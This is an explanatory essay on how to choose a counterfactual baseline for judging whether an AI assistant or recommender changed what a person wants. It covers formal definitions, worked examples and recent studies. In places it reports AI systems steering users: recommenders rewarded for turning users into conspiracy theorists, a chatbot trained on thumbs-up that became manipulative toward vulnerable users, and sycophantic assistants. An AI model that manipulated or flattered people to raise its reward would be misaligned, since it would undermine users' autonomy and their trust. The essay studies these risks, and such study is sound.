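# What a Person Would Have Wanted Without the AI: Choosing a Baseline for Preference Change

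## Influence compared with what: the question and its standard definition

Preference change is the ordinary process by which people come to want different things over time. AI researchers study it because recommender feeds, chatbots and assistants now contribute to it. To say that such a system changed what a person wants is to compare what they want now with what they would have wanted if the system had never acted. Nobody can observe what they would have wanted, so anyone making the claim has to infer or stipulate it. The course of events they assume in doing so is the baseline, and different baselines can give different answers about the same person.

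Suppose that in January a nurse named Mara likes her ward and wants a day shift. She talks to an AI assistant every evening about the rota, her mother's care and money. By December she wants to leave nursing and start a company that supplies temporary staff to care homes. Over the same months, a friend from her training years has started a company, and Mara has heard people who start companies praised on podcasts on her way to work and repeatedly seen online advertisements for business bank accounts. Did the assistant change what she wants?

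Mara's chat history cannot settle whether it did, because the log records only what she asked while she had the assistant. From June onwards she raises the company herself almost nightly and the assistant only answers, which looks like evidence that it did not. But according to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so a run of similar requests can come from an existing preference, from earlier exposure, or from both.

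### Terms, and three jobs for a baseline

In economics and most AI research, a preference is a ranking of some options above others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which researchers infer what people prefer from what they choose and then represent the strength of each preference as a number. A rule that assigns these numbers is called a utility function or, in machine learning, a reward function. This method leaves out many differences between kinds of preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Mara's new wish could belong to more than one of these levels. She may still want security for her mother, as she always has, and have found a different means to it, or she may have stopped thinking of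 herself as a nurse.

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its action in each situation. For example, one assistant's policy might be to encourage every business idea, while another's might be to reply with a cash-flow forecast. A counterfactual is what would have happened if some specified thing had been different. Mara's year has many counterfactuals, such as the same year without the friend, without the podcasts, or with a blunter assistant. A baseline is the course of events that someone chooses to compare with the system's actual effect. The induced preference shift is the difference between the preferences Mara developed with the assistant and her preferences in the baseline.

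People want baselines for three purposes, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One purpose of a baseline is to measure influence. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) had AI agents choose Facebook pages for 1,000 users and compared the picks with pages drawn from preferences the same users had already expressed without an agent. The agents' picks were less distinctive, but the effect was small: about 0.2 standard deviations for a generic agent and 0.08 for an agent given a description of the user. This baseline is easy to obtain because it is a record of past preferences. For the same reason, the study measured how far the agents' choices departed from what people used to like, and doesn't show what they would have come to like by now.

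Another purpose is to limit influence. Designers make the baseline part of the system's instructions, and penalise or stop the system when people's preferences move too far from the path they would otherwise have taken. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used one baseline both to score the shifts that a recommender causes and to train recommenders that cause less of them. They took the idea from research on AI side effects, where designers also need some picture of the world the system should have left alone.

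The most ambitious purpose of a baseline is to supply the preferences that an AI should serve. In December Mara asks the assistant to draft her resignation letter. If the assistant produced her wish to resign, then in serving that wish it seems to be meeting a standard it set itself. Serving her initial preferences, those she held in January, has a different problem. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), systems that align closely with people's historical preferences risk anchoring them to values that are going out of date, and widespread use could slow change across society. The preferences Mara would have developed by December without the assistant avoid both problems, because they are up to date and the assistant did not influence them.

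The stakes rise from one purpose to the next. Suppose the best available baseline has Mara still content on her ward in December. As a measurement, it shows that the assistant shifted her preferences, and someone may want to look into how. As a limit, it implies that the assistant should have held back during the summer. As the source of the preferences to serve, it implies that when Mara, an adult, asks for help with a company, the assistant should follow the wishes of a hypothetical Mara instead. A baseline with a wide margin of error might be good enough to flag a case for review, but much more is needed to justify overruling her.

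### Why a system might gain from changing people

The question is more pressing if some AI systems are rewarded for changing people, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a social media algorithm rewarded for clicks can do better by making people's clicks easier to predict than by simply showing them what they like. In his account, people with more extreme political views click more predictably, so the reward favours making people more extreme even if nobody at the company intends it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called the claim bold and surprising and asked for data.

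In 2022, Carroll and colleagues explained why a recommender might change its users' preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because strong tastes bring more engagement than lukewarm ones. A recommender that plans only for the next click gains little from this, but one that maximises engagement over a long period can benefit from first moving people towards the tastes that are easier to satisfy. In their simulation, a recommender that planned ahead got an engagement score of 7.49 from its simulated users, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. The researchers then scored the same choices by the preferences those users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. By that measure, the far-sighted recommender scored −1.09 and the short-sighted one 2.01. The far-sighted recommender's users were highly engaged with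 things they would not have cared for after random recommendations. The experiment shows that the incentive can work as described, but not how often it does, since the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement and wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed.

Language models can have similar incentives. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described taking a safety-trained chatbot and training it further with a reward for thumbs-up from users. The reward went up, and manipulative behaviour appeared in rare cases; Carroll's example was a user whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. There is also narrower evidence from real users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that assistants with a relationship-seeking manner can lead people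 to see AI as a friend and create demand for more AI companionship. People come to want what the assistant offers, as Russell's argument would predict, though the finding does not by itself show that a training reward produced this pattern.

### The definition

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) provides the definition that later work builds on. The paper says that anyone who claims a system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" Its answer is the way the person's reward function would have developed without the system.

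The starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states *S* the world can be in, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function *R* that scores every step. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total score over a horizon of *H* steps. The model has a single, fixed reward function, so it cannot represent a person whose tastes change.

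Carroll and colleagues add one ingredient. A dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is a list of five things, ⟨*S*, *Θ*, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩. The new one, *Θ*, is a set of "cognitive states" θ that the person can be in, each with a reward function *R*_θ of its own. The transition function now covers the person as well as the world:

*T*(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The model gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state, given the current state of the world (*s*), the person's current cognitive state (θ) and the system's action (*a*). For Mara, *s* might include her savings and her shifts, *a* is the assistant's reply this evening, and θ is whatever determines how she would rate that reply. A message urging her to resign scores low under her January θ and high under her December θ, and the model doesn't specify which score counts.

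The DR-MDP makes explicit the decision about how to score a step when the earlier θ and the later θ disagree about it. Mathematically, we could simplify the model by treating θ as one more fact about the world and going back to a single reward function that depends on it, but someone would still have to decide how that function scores such a step. The most direct choice is to score each step by the preferences Mara has at that moment, which is a substantive position about whose opinion matters.

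The breadth of θ affects what counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would output if run on that person now. Such techniques pick up beliefs, moods, hunger and habits of judgement as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a full stomach or a corrected belief as a change in reward, but they doubt that anyone can separate these factors cleanly. So if the assistant truthfully tells Mara that care homes in her town are short of staff, and she warms to the company as a result, the change may register in the same way as one produced by flattery.

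A person passes through a path of cognitive states, ξ^θ = (θ_0, …, θ_{H−1}). Under the inaction policy, π_noop, the system always does nothing.

- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over such paths when the system follows the inaction policy, P(ξ^θ | π_noop). (Definition 5)
- A policy π influences the reward if it produces any other distribution: P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop). (Definition 6)
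- An objective creates incentives for reward influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the reward. (Definition 7)

For preferences, the first of these is called natural preference evolution. "Natural" is a technical term here, and it includes other people's influence. The friend, the podcasts and the advertisements continue under the inaction policy as they did in the real year, so whatever they do to Mara on their own is part of the baseline.

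The definition compares probability distributions over what a person will want. Suppose Mara has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a company by December if the assistant does nothing, and a 60 per cent chance given how it actually behaves. The distributions differ, so the assistant's policy influences her. If she does want a company in December, the definition doesn't settle whether she would have wanted one anyway, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether the assistant was responsible.

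Any difference between the paths satisfies Definition 6, even a rise in Mara's chance of wanting a company from 30 to 30.1 per cent. Reaching the same wish two months sooner would also count, because the definition compares whole paths and not only their end points. Finding out how much influence there was requires adding a measure of distance. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues offer a stricter notion that is also yes-or-no. An incentive for influence *towards* a given θ exists if that θ is the person's most likely final state under an optimal policy but not under inaction. If Mara's only alternative is staying a nurse, a policy that raises her chance of wanting a company from 30 to 60 per cent meets this test, but one that raises it to 40 does not.

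Definition 7 is also broad in that it covers side effects that the system gains nothing from. Suppose designers reward an assistant only for brevity, and its short answers happen to leave out the risks of self-employment. If every optimal policy shifts Mara's preferences in this way, the objective creates an "incentive" for influence, even though the assistant's score doesn't depend on her preferences. Other researchers reserve the word for cases where the system scores better *by* steering the person, which is more exactly a control incentive. Carroll and colleagues chose the wider sense deliberately, since accidental influence may do as much harm as influence that improves the score. The drawback is that readers can no longer tell from the word why the influence occurs.

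### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The example with which Carroll and colleagues illustrate all this has one person, two cognitive states and two actions. Bob starts out with no time for conspiracy theories. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy videos or does nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; if it does nothing, he is back to (or stays in) his original frame of mind. His scores depend on which Bob is doing the scoring:

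| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him the videos, even if he somehow becomes a believer, while Bob the believer wants it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards, which the paper calls normative ambiguity.

Suppose the system maximises what they call real-time reward, the total of the scores Bob gives at each step according to his state at that step. This is close to what an engagement-driven recommender does, since clicks come from the present user. Doing nothing earns 10 a step, or 10*H* over the horizon. Showing the videos every time earns −100 at the first step, because original Bob hates them, and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100(*H* − 2). Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing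 the videos earns 0. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100, and over thirty they are 300 and 2,800. For any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist at once and keep him that way, because his later scores outweigh the −100 from original Bob.

The paper also proves a more general result of this kind for finite models without randomness in which the person can change once and never change back. If the average score per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always bring the change about. Bob's case illustrates the idea, but the theorem doesn't cover it because he can change back. Shortening the horizon does not always prevent such influence. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait raises the score immediately and damages trust only later, so the system with the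 shortest horizon is the one that uses it.

Measured against the inaction baseline, the policy that always shows the videos influences Bob. He is certain to stay in his original state under inaction, but under this policy he leaves it after one step and never returns, so the distributions differ. Since this is the only optimal policy at three steps or more, the real-time objective creates an incentive for influence.

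The definition gives a less expected result if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. In the example, he would drift back to his original state if the system did nothing, so a system that keeps showing him videos influences him even though his preferences stay the same. Comparing Bob with his preferences when the system started would miss this influence. This is an advantage of the definition, because keeping a person's preferences in place can be as much an intervention as changing them. But the result depends on the assumption that a conspiracy theorist left alone recovers. If such people tend to stay as they are, the same videos might not count as influence. Only knowledge of how people change can settle which assumption is right.

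Some readers will object that the numbers were chosen to produce the result, and that if original Bob truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first exposure far below −100. He could, but to deter a system with a thirty-step horizon he would need a score below −2,600. Carroll and colleagues reply that this amounts to strategic voting. Original Bob would be choosing his score to outweigh those of his later self, who could then raise his own in response, and so on without end. The exchange shows that the real-time objective assumes the scores of different selves can be added on a common scale. That assumption is open to dispute, and without it the 2,800 has no clear meaning.

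### The same numbers, a different story

The next example uses the same mathematics with a different story. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gets her moving and energised, and she then scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. When the trainer stops nudging her, she becomes tired again.

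Diana's example has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, and the baseline gives the same result. The trainer influences Diana, and over three steps or more the real-time objective gives it an incentive to do so. Yet many people who want the recommender to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to get Diana off the couch. The paper is more cautious, noting that nudging a woman who has said she does not want it may be paternalistic, and its tally of policies marks this one as hard to assess. It is enough for the paper's argument that someone could reasonably judge the two cases differently.

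They conclude from this that even if there is a right way to act in each case, it may not be possible to identify it from the structure of the model. If a system finds itself at random in one of the two stories, any general rule that uses only states, actions, transitions and scores must treat Bob and Diana alike. If the right actions differ, the rule gets one of the cases wrong.

A natural reply is that the model leaves out facts that would distinguish the two cases. Conspiracy videos mislead people and exercise does not, and Diana might endorse the nudges on a calm Sunday, while Bob might never endorse the videos. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything of moral relevance from real people and express it as rewards. The reply seems right about where the difference lies, but it doesn't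 support using the baseline to judge influence. The facts that separate Bob from Diana concern how the change came about and whether the person would stand by it, not the distance between two paths.

A perfect comparison with the year Mara would have had without the assistant would show whether it influenced her, but not whether it wronged her. The assistant might have worn down her doubts with flattery, or it might have taught her to read a balance sheet. A designer who uses the baseline as a limit would try to prevent both kinds of influence. A designer who uses it to decide which preferences to serve would defer in both cases to what Mara would have wanted without the assistant. Each use needs a further argument for why the path without the system deserves such respect, and the definition does not contain one.

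Carroll and colleagues assume that a system has an inaction policy, a way of "doing nothing", but they admit that it is hard to ground in practice. They defend it as a tool for theoretical analysis, and add that when nobody can say what inaction would be, designers have more reason to be cautious about influence. In their clickbait example, the recommender can only serve news or clickbait. They chose news as the inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would serve it by default, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. Their 2022 paper used random recommendations instead. Inaction is no easier to define for an assistant like Mara's. Taken literally, it would mean a year of blank replies, and she would have closed the app on the second evening and taken her questions elsewhere.

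## Which world counts as the world without the AI

Mara could have spent the year without the assistant in several ways. She might have had the app and got nothing useful from it, never downloaded it, or used a rival. She might have talked to a careers adviser, or lived in a country where nobody had such an assistant. "Without the AI" could mean any of these, and whether the assistant changed her depends on which one the speaker means.

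### Mara as she was in January

The simplest comparison is with the preferences Mara held in January. This assumes they would have stayed the same without the assistant, so it attributes her whole shift from the ward to the company to the assistant, including whatever her friend contributed. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues call this proposal "very crude". People change their preferences all the time, and a system that aimed only to keep users near their initial preferences would end up trying to prevent those changes.

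They used the users' starting preferences anyway, alongside random recommendations, to avoid relying on a single standard. Both standards rated their far-sighted recommender below the short-sighted one, but by different amounts. For the same recommenders and the same user choices, the gap was 2.07 points by the users' starting preferences and one and a half times that by the random-recommendation standard.

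### An assistant that stays silent

A silent assistant makes little sense as a baseline over a whole year, because Mara would soon stop using it. It is a more sensible baseline over ten minutes, and several recent experiments use some version of it.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing, three quarters of them talked through one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to help people think and never to recommend anything. The rest saw the same screen without the input box and read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma. Immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values relative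 to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the difference came from values about getting ahead.

Since the readers also read AI-written text, this comparison isolates the effect of conversation. If the text changed people's values, it could have done so in both groups, and the experiment would not have detected it. The equivalent for Mara would be an assistant that sent her a page of facts about care-home staffing every evening and took no questions. If she still wanted the company in that world, the conversations made no difference, but the facts might have.

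Other researchers use a baseline in which people still talk to an AI, but about an unrelated topic. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a quarter, the control group, discussed travel. Half of the policy topics concerned chatbots, and the researchers worried that simply using one might change people's views on how companies should design them. Having the control group use a chatbot too accounts for that effect. For Mara, the equivalent baseline is a world where her assistant helps plan her holidays but won't discuss work or money. Comparing her with that world would show whether discussing those subjects mattered, but it would miss any effect of having a friendly machine to talk to every evening.

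### An app she never installed

Most people probably take "without the AI" to mean that only the product is removed and everything else in Mara's year stays the same. But she would have done something else with her evenings. If she would have watched television, she might still have wanted a day shift in December, in which case the assistant made the difference. If she would have called the friend who runs a company, she might have wanted a company of her own by August anyway.

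A related difficulty arises with the no-AI group in the three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Participants with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those without one only filled in a survey at the start and another at the end. Any difference between the groups could come from the AI or from thinking about one's own life on twelve occasions. Adding a group that wrote in a diary twelve times would help to separate the two, though keeping a diary can also change what a person wants.

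### The ideal user and the random recommender

Carroll and colleagues arrived at their main baseline in two steps. They first asked what it would mean for preferences to shift "naturally", and answered by imagining an "omniscient" user. This user can directly access and take in all the content there is, rather than a recommender's short, slanted list, and has full control over how their own preferences develop. An ideal Mara could read the story of every nurse who left, stayed, came back or went bankrupt, then use all of it to decide which preferences she wanted to have.

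Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers substituted a user who gets random recommendations and defined "natural preferences" as whatever that user comes to prefer. They claim only that random selection removes the recommender's agency, and with it the ability to change what users believe is available.

How closely the stand-in resembles the ideal depends partly on the catalogue. In the simulation, users expect future feeds to exaggerate the mix of items in the present one. The model cubes each kind of item's share of the current feed, then rescales the results to add up to one. Users then drift towards preferences that the expected feed would satisfy. The researchers spread their content evenly across all tastes, so a random feed was even too, and cubing and rescaling equal shares leaves them unchanged. Users shown a random feed therefore had an accurate idea of what was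 available, as the ideal user would.

That no longer holds when the catalogue is uneven. Suppose that 60 per cent of the items celebrate starting a business and 40 per cent are about other things. By the same rule, people with a random feed would come to expect about 77 per cent business content. A random recommender passes on the catalogue's slant, and in this model the users' own habits of thought then exaggerate it. On a real platform, earlier recommenders would have caused part of the slant, because people make what the algorithm has rewarded.

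The simulation leaves out the other half of the ideal, in which users steer their own change. The simulated users' preferences shift towards whatever is convenient given the feed they expect. They must also pick something from every list they see, which the researchers concede is unrealistic, and they suggest adding an option to choose nothing. Random output also changes people's preferences. The random recommender is best understood as a feed that nobody is steering, which is useful to have but has little to do with a person who sees everything and chooses freely.

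The method is also hard to apply to Mara's assistant, which has no catalogue to draw from. If it replied with random words, she would stop using it as quickly as if its replies were blank. A designer could instead have it pick at random from a list of sensible answers (stay, retrain, ask for a transfer, start a company), but whoever wrote the list would then largely determine the verdict. The method suits her podcast app much better, where it would show whether the app's choice of episodes had exposed her to more company founders than a random choice would have.

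### A chronological feed

Many critics of social media picture life without the algorithm differently, as a feed of posts from the accounts people follow, newest first. This idea has been examined most thoroughly in a debate about law. By 2022, several proposed laws in the United States and Europe used the word "amplification" for what algorithms do to harmful content, without defining it precisely. In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) imagined a judge with full access to a platform's data who must decide whether the platform amplified, say, a defamatory article. They argued that the judge would have to ask "amplified relative to what?" and that this question has no neutral answer.

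A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. It does not filter out spam, and it can contain a higher proportion of borderline material than a more sophisticated ranking. On Facebook, someone would have to decide whether it includes posts from groups the user has joined, or posts that friends have commented on. On Spotify, YouTube or Google News, a list of every new item in order of arrival would be useless. Stray and colleagues also considered a standard textbook algorithm and the platform's previous version, and found that neither was obviously impartial.

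The best argument for chronological order is that people can understand it. One American bill would have protected platforms from liability for feeds that sort items by date, alphabetically, at random or by simple popularity, because a reasonable user can see how the order arises. That is a good reason to offer such a feed, but a transparent feed can still change what people want. Suppose Mara's friend posts about her company six times a day. A chronological feed would show Mara all six posts, while a ranking algorithm might show her only one because she has been scrolling past them. The chronological feed would then push Mara more towards starting a company than the algorithm would.

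The judge's task is also easier than measuring a change in preferences. Once the judge has chosen a baseline, a measure and a threshold (the writers' example is ten per cent more people seeing the article), the platform can at least count views. Nobody has a similar count of how much Mara wants to leave nursing, and her assistant has no feed that could be put in date order to serve as a baseline.

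### Another version, or another product

A year later, the same writers gave up looking for a neutral baseline. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) proposed measuring "relative algorithmic amplification", the difference in what people see under two algorithms when user behaviour is held constant. They asked researchers to specify the content, the baseline and the time horizon, count how often people saw the content, and separate the algorithm's effect from that of its users. They thought comparing several algorithms was more useful than comparing only two.

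Their practice of naming the alternative carries over to preference change, but their measure does not carry over directly. They want to hold users' behaviour constant, and they admit that this is difficult, partly because what people see may influence what they prefer. Mara's case is about that influence.

In their chatbot study, Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI, but they reported their main results relative to a neutral AI because they wanted to measure the effect of active affirmation. After three weeks, people with a sycophantic assistant, one that affirms whatever its user thinks, rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. Language models tend to flatter, so the researchers had to construct the neutral AI, using a second model to remove any remaining validating language from each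 reply. A comparison with an ordinary, mildly flattering assistant would probably have shown a smaller effect.

This kind of baseline misses any influence that the two products share. The conversations in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved people in much the same direction whichever company's model they used. The effects of the three models differed by at most 0.12 points, so anyone who compared them only with one another would have concluded that the models had very little effect. Hewitt and colleagues likewise found no overall difference in how their six models changed people's views. If Mara's assistant and its rivals all respond favorably to business ideas, her assistant will seem to have hardly influenced her when compared with a rival. That comparison might help her choose between them, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to use one at all.

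### A human in the same role

Some systems are meant to change people. A good tutoring program gives its pupils tastes they would not otherwise have had, so comparing it with doing nothing would count every success as interference. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline vary with the setting. They suggest that it may be minimal intervention in some contexts, but that in education it may be a human tutor.

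They put this into a formula that limits how far a system may move someone. With π the system's policy and π_0 the reference policy, here the tutor's, the influence at time *t* is

Δ_θ(t; π, π_0) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t])

where θ_t is the person's preference state, E the average over possible outcomes, and *d* a measure of distance. Designers cap both the total over the whole period and the change at any single step. An AI tutor may then make a child love algebra, as long as a human tutor would have done so to a similar degree and at a similar pace. One flaw is that the formula compares averages. A program that left half its pupils loving algebra and half hating it could come out level with a tutor who left everyone mildly interested.

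For Mara, the obvious human to replace the AI is a careers adviser, but it could equally be her friend, her ward manager or a stranger, and their advice would differ. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for its choice of human comparison. One study that found AI more sycophantic than people had taken most of its human replies from Reddit, where people customarily argue. To compare AI with humans under matched conditions, they gave people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant who had similar instructions, and some with nobody.

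The AI affirmed what people were inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, and the human advisers in 47 per cent. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An AI that is clearly more flattering than a human adviser may therefore have little effect on what people decide, although the evidence that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice is weak. Only 64 per cent of the people who talked to a human believed that they had. The results were much the same among those who did believe it, but "a human in the same role" is becoming harder to arrange as a baseline now that people expect to meet a machine.

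A human baseline can also change what a result seems to mean. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, against 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human stranger. With the human conversation as the baseline, the AI shifted preferences by almost 25 percentage points. But the group sizes in the paper imply that about 68 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second had picked the AI at the outset. With those initial choices as the baseline, talking to the AI raised the share choosing an AI by two or three points, while talking to the stranger lowered it by about 17.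 These figures are rough because the questions before and after were not identical, but they suggest that much of the gap came from talking to the stranger.

A group can also fill the human role. Hewitt and colleagues compared the AI's effect on people's views with the effect of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again. Across the 65 proposals, the average shifts after talking to an AI tended to go in the same direction as those after deliberation. But the polls had brought people's opinions closer together, and there was no sign that the AI did. This baseline keeps some of the ideal user's appeal, because participants hear a wide range of considerations before they make up their minds, and it has the advantage of using real people. However, it covers public policy,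 not personal decisions such as whether Mara should leave her ward.

### A society with no such AI

The largest change is to remove the technology from everybody. Mara's friend may never have started her company in that world, since an AI assistant wrote her business plan in the actual one. The podcast hosts have less to be excited about, and the bank finds its customers in some older way. If Mara stays a nurse in that world, AI changed what she wants, but her own assistant may have contributed nothing to the change.

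Because so much else differs, it is hard to say anything definite about Mara in this world. Stray and colleagues point out that journalists, politicians and rival platforms respond when even a single recommender changes its algorithm. When Facebook gave less prominence to sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers turned to sensational posts about crime. A platform that tests an algorithm on half its users also affects the other half, because the two halves talk to each other. It could run the test in one country at a time, or keep a small group permanently on the old feed, as Twitter did, but neither isolates the groups completely. Stray and colleagues doubt that a constantly changing platform ever settles into a stable state that someone could measure. There is even more reason to doubt this of a whole society that has reorganised itself around AI.

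### When the worlds part

Each of these comparisons also needs a date on which the two worlds separate. Carroll and colleagues distinguish two questions. A designer can take users as they are today and ask how a new recommender would change them. Or the designer can "turn back time" and ask what the same users would be like if they had used the new recommender since their first day on the platform. The first approach leaves out harm that earlier recommenders may already have done by pushing people to extremes, because those extremes become the starting point.

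If the two worlds diverge in June, when Mara is already bringing up the company herself, she may well pursue it without the assistant too. By that comparison, the assistant had very little effect. If they diverge in January, only one world includes the spring conversations that may have given her the idea, and the assistant's effect could look large. But even the January comparison takes some algorithmic influence as given, because Mara had already spent years with feeds arranged by other algorithms. Another option, from work on AI side effects, is to restart the comparison at every step, which has its own advantages and drawbacks.

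When researchers measure preferences also matters. The shift Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared by the time people had advised on one more dilemma without AI. Stray and colleagues note that in some experiments users took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm. Researchers who stop measuring too early can mistake a temporary shift for a changed preference, or miss a change that takes months to appear.

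### What she would have used instead

If Mara had not installed this assistant, she might well have installed another. If that one would also have talked her into the company, then by the usual comparison this product made no difference, because she would want the company either way. Both makers could correctly say this of their own product, yet assistants would be the reason she is leaving nursing. When several products would have had the same effect, removing them one at a time shows no influence from any of them, so the comparison has to remove them all together.

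We still need to know what Mara would have done without them, and her own answer in December is unreliable. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, whom people wanted to confide in next depended on whom they had just talked to. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected that being understood by someone close to them would take more effort, compared with people who had talked to a neutral AI. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. Both effects were small, but if they build up over a year, Mara might name another chatbot in December even though she would have rung her friend in January. The comparison should therefore use the substitute she would have turned to on the date when the two worlds diverge.

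### Matching the world to the job

The right world to use when measuring influence depends on the decision somebody has to make. A company considering withdrawing an update should compare it with the previous version. Mara, who is wondering whether to delete the app, needs a comparison with the world in which she never had it, including whatever she would have done with her evenings. A government considering rules for all such assistants needs a comparison with a society without them, even if it can only roughly estimate what that society would be like. These comparisons can produce different results without any of them being wrong, which is a reason to report more than one.

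Designers must be able to run or simulate the baseline world. If the baseline limits influence, they should also be content for people to live close to it, because the system will try to keep them there. The January preferences fail because nobody should stay the same for a year. A random feed is easy to run, but few people would choose the tastes it would give them. It works better as a warning sign, and Carroll and colleagues say that a large departure from it should prompt investigation. Where a system's purpose is to teach or advise, the influence a competent human would have is a more reasonable limit. A system that keeps a gambler close to the path he would have followed without it keeps him gambling, and Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

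An AI should serve the preferences a person would have in some other world only if there is a good reason to defer to them. Of all the candidates, the ideal user's preferences have the strongest claim, because that person knows what is available and has chosen how to change, but this is also the candidate nobody can observe. It is easier to estimate what Mara would have wanted if she had never installed the app. The assistant would not have influenced those wishes, though her friend, the podcasts, and a bank that wanted her to open a business account still would have.

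## Whether any preference develops naturally

The assistant's maker could turn those other influences into a defence. Because of them, the wishes Mara would have had by December without the app would be no more her own than the ones she has now. Why should anyone treat them as a standard? The argument has two premises:

1. A baseline has standing only if the preferences in it are free of outside influence.
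2. Other people shape every preference a person acquires.

The argument that no baseline has standing, because no preference develops naturally, could rule out using one to measure an AI's influence, to limit that influence, or to supply the preferences the AI should serve. If it rules out all three uses, nobody can say that an AI changed what a person wants, however hard it pushed. The argument is much easier to accept if it rules out only the last.

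### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists debated both premises more than sixty years ago, when the suspected influence was advertising. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that rich countries overrate the production of more goods. The usual defence of production is that people want the goods. Galbraith replied that a person's wants are urgent only if they are "original with himself", and that nobody can defend production as satisfying wants that it creates.

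Galbraith imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots, or orange squash. If the demons turn up on their own, it makes sense to find him the shirts. If he bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirs them up further, he might do better to get rid of some demons. As an account of the dispute on Econlib points out, Galbraith was willing to satisfy wants with bizarre or even immoral origins. His main objection was to a process that creates wants and is then credited with satisfying them.

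In Galbraith's account, production creates wants in two ways: people want what they see their neighbours have, and firms advertise. He also thought a want must be weak if advertising can produce it, because a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him about food. If demand for a product exists only because somebody contrived it, he held that it has no urgency apart from that contrivance.

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Friedrich Hayek accepted that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He thought that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and schools deliberately teach a taste for them, sometimes employing writers to do it. Hayek argued that if a want were worthless because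 producing the good had created it, literature and the rest of culture would be worthless too.

Hayek accepts the sceptic's second premise but rejects the first. The second does seem true of Mara. Even her wish to sleep at night, perhaps the closest thing she has to an innate want, is expressed as a request for a day shift, and shifts are an arrangement that hospitals created. But if learned wants can matter as much as Hayek says, the preferences in a baseline still matter even though Mara learned them from a friend.

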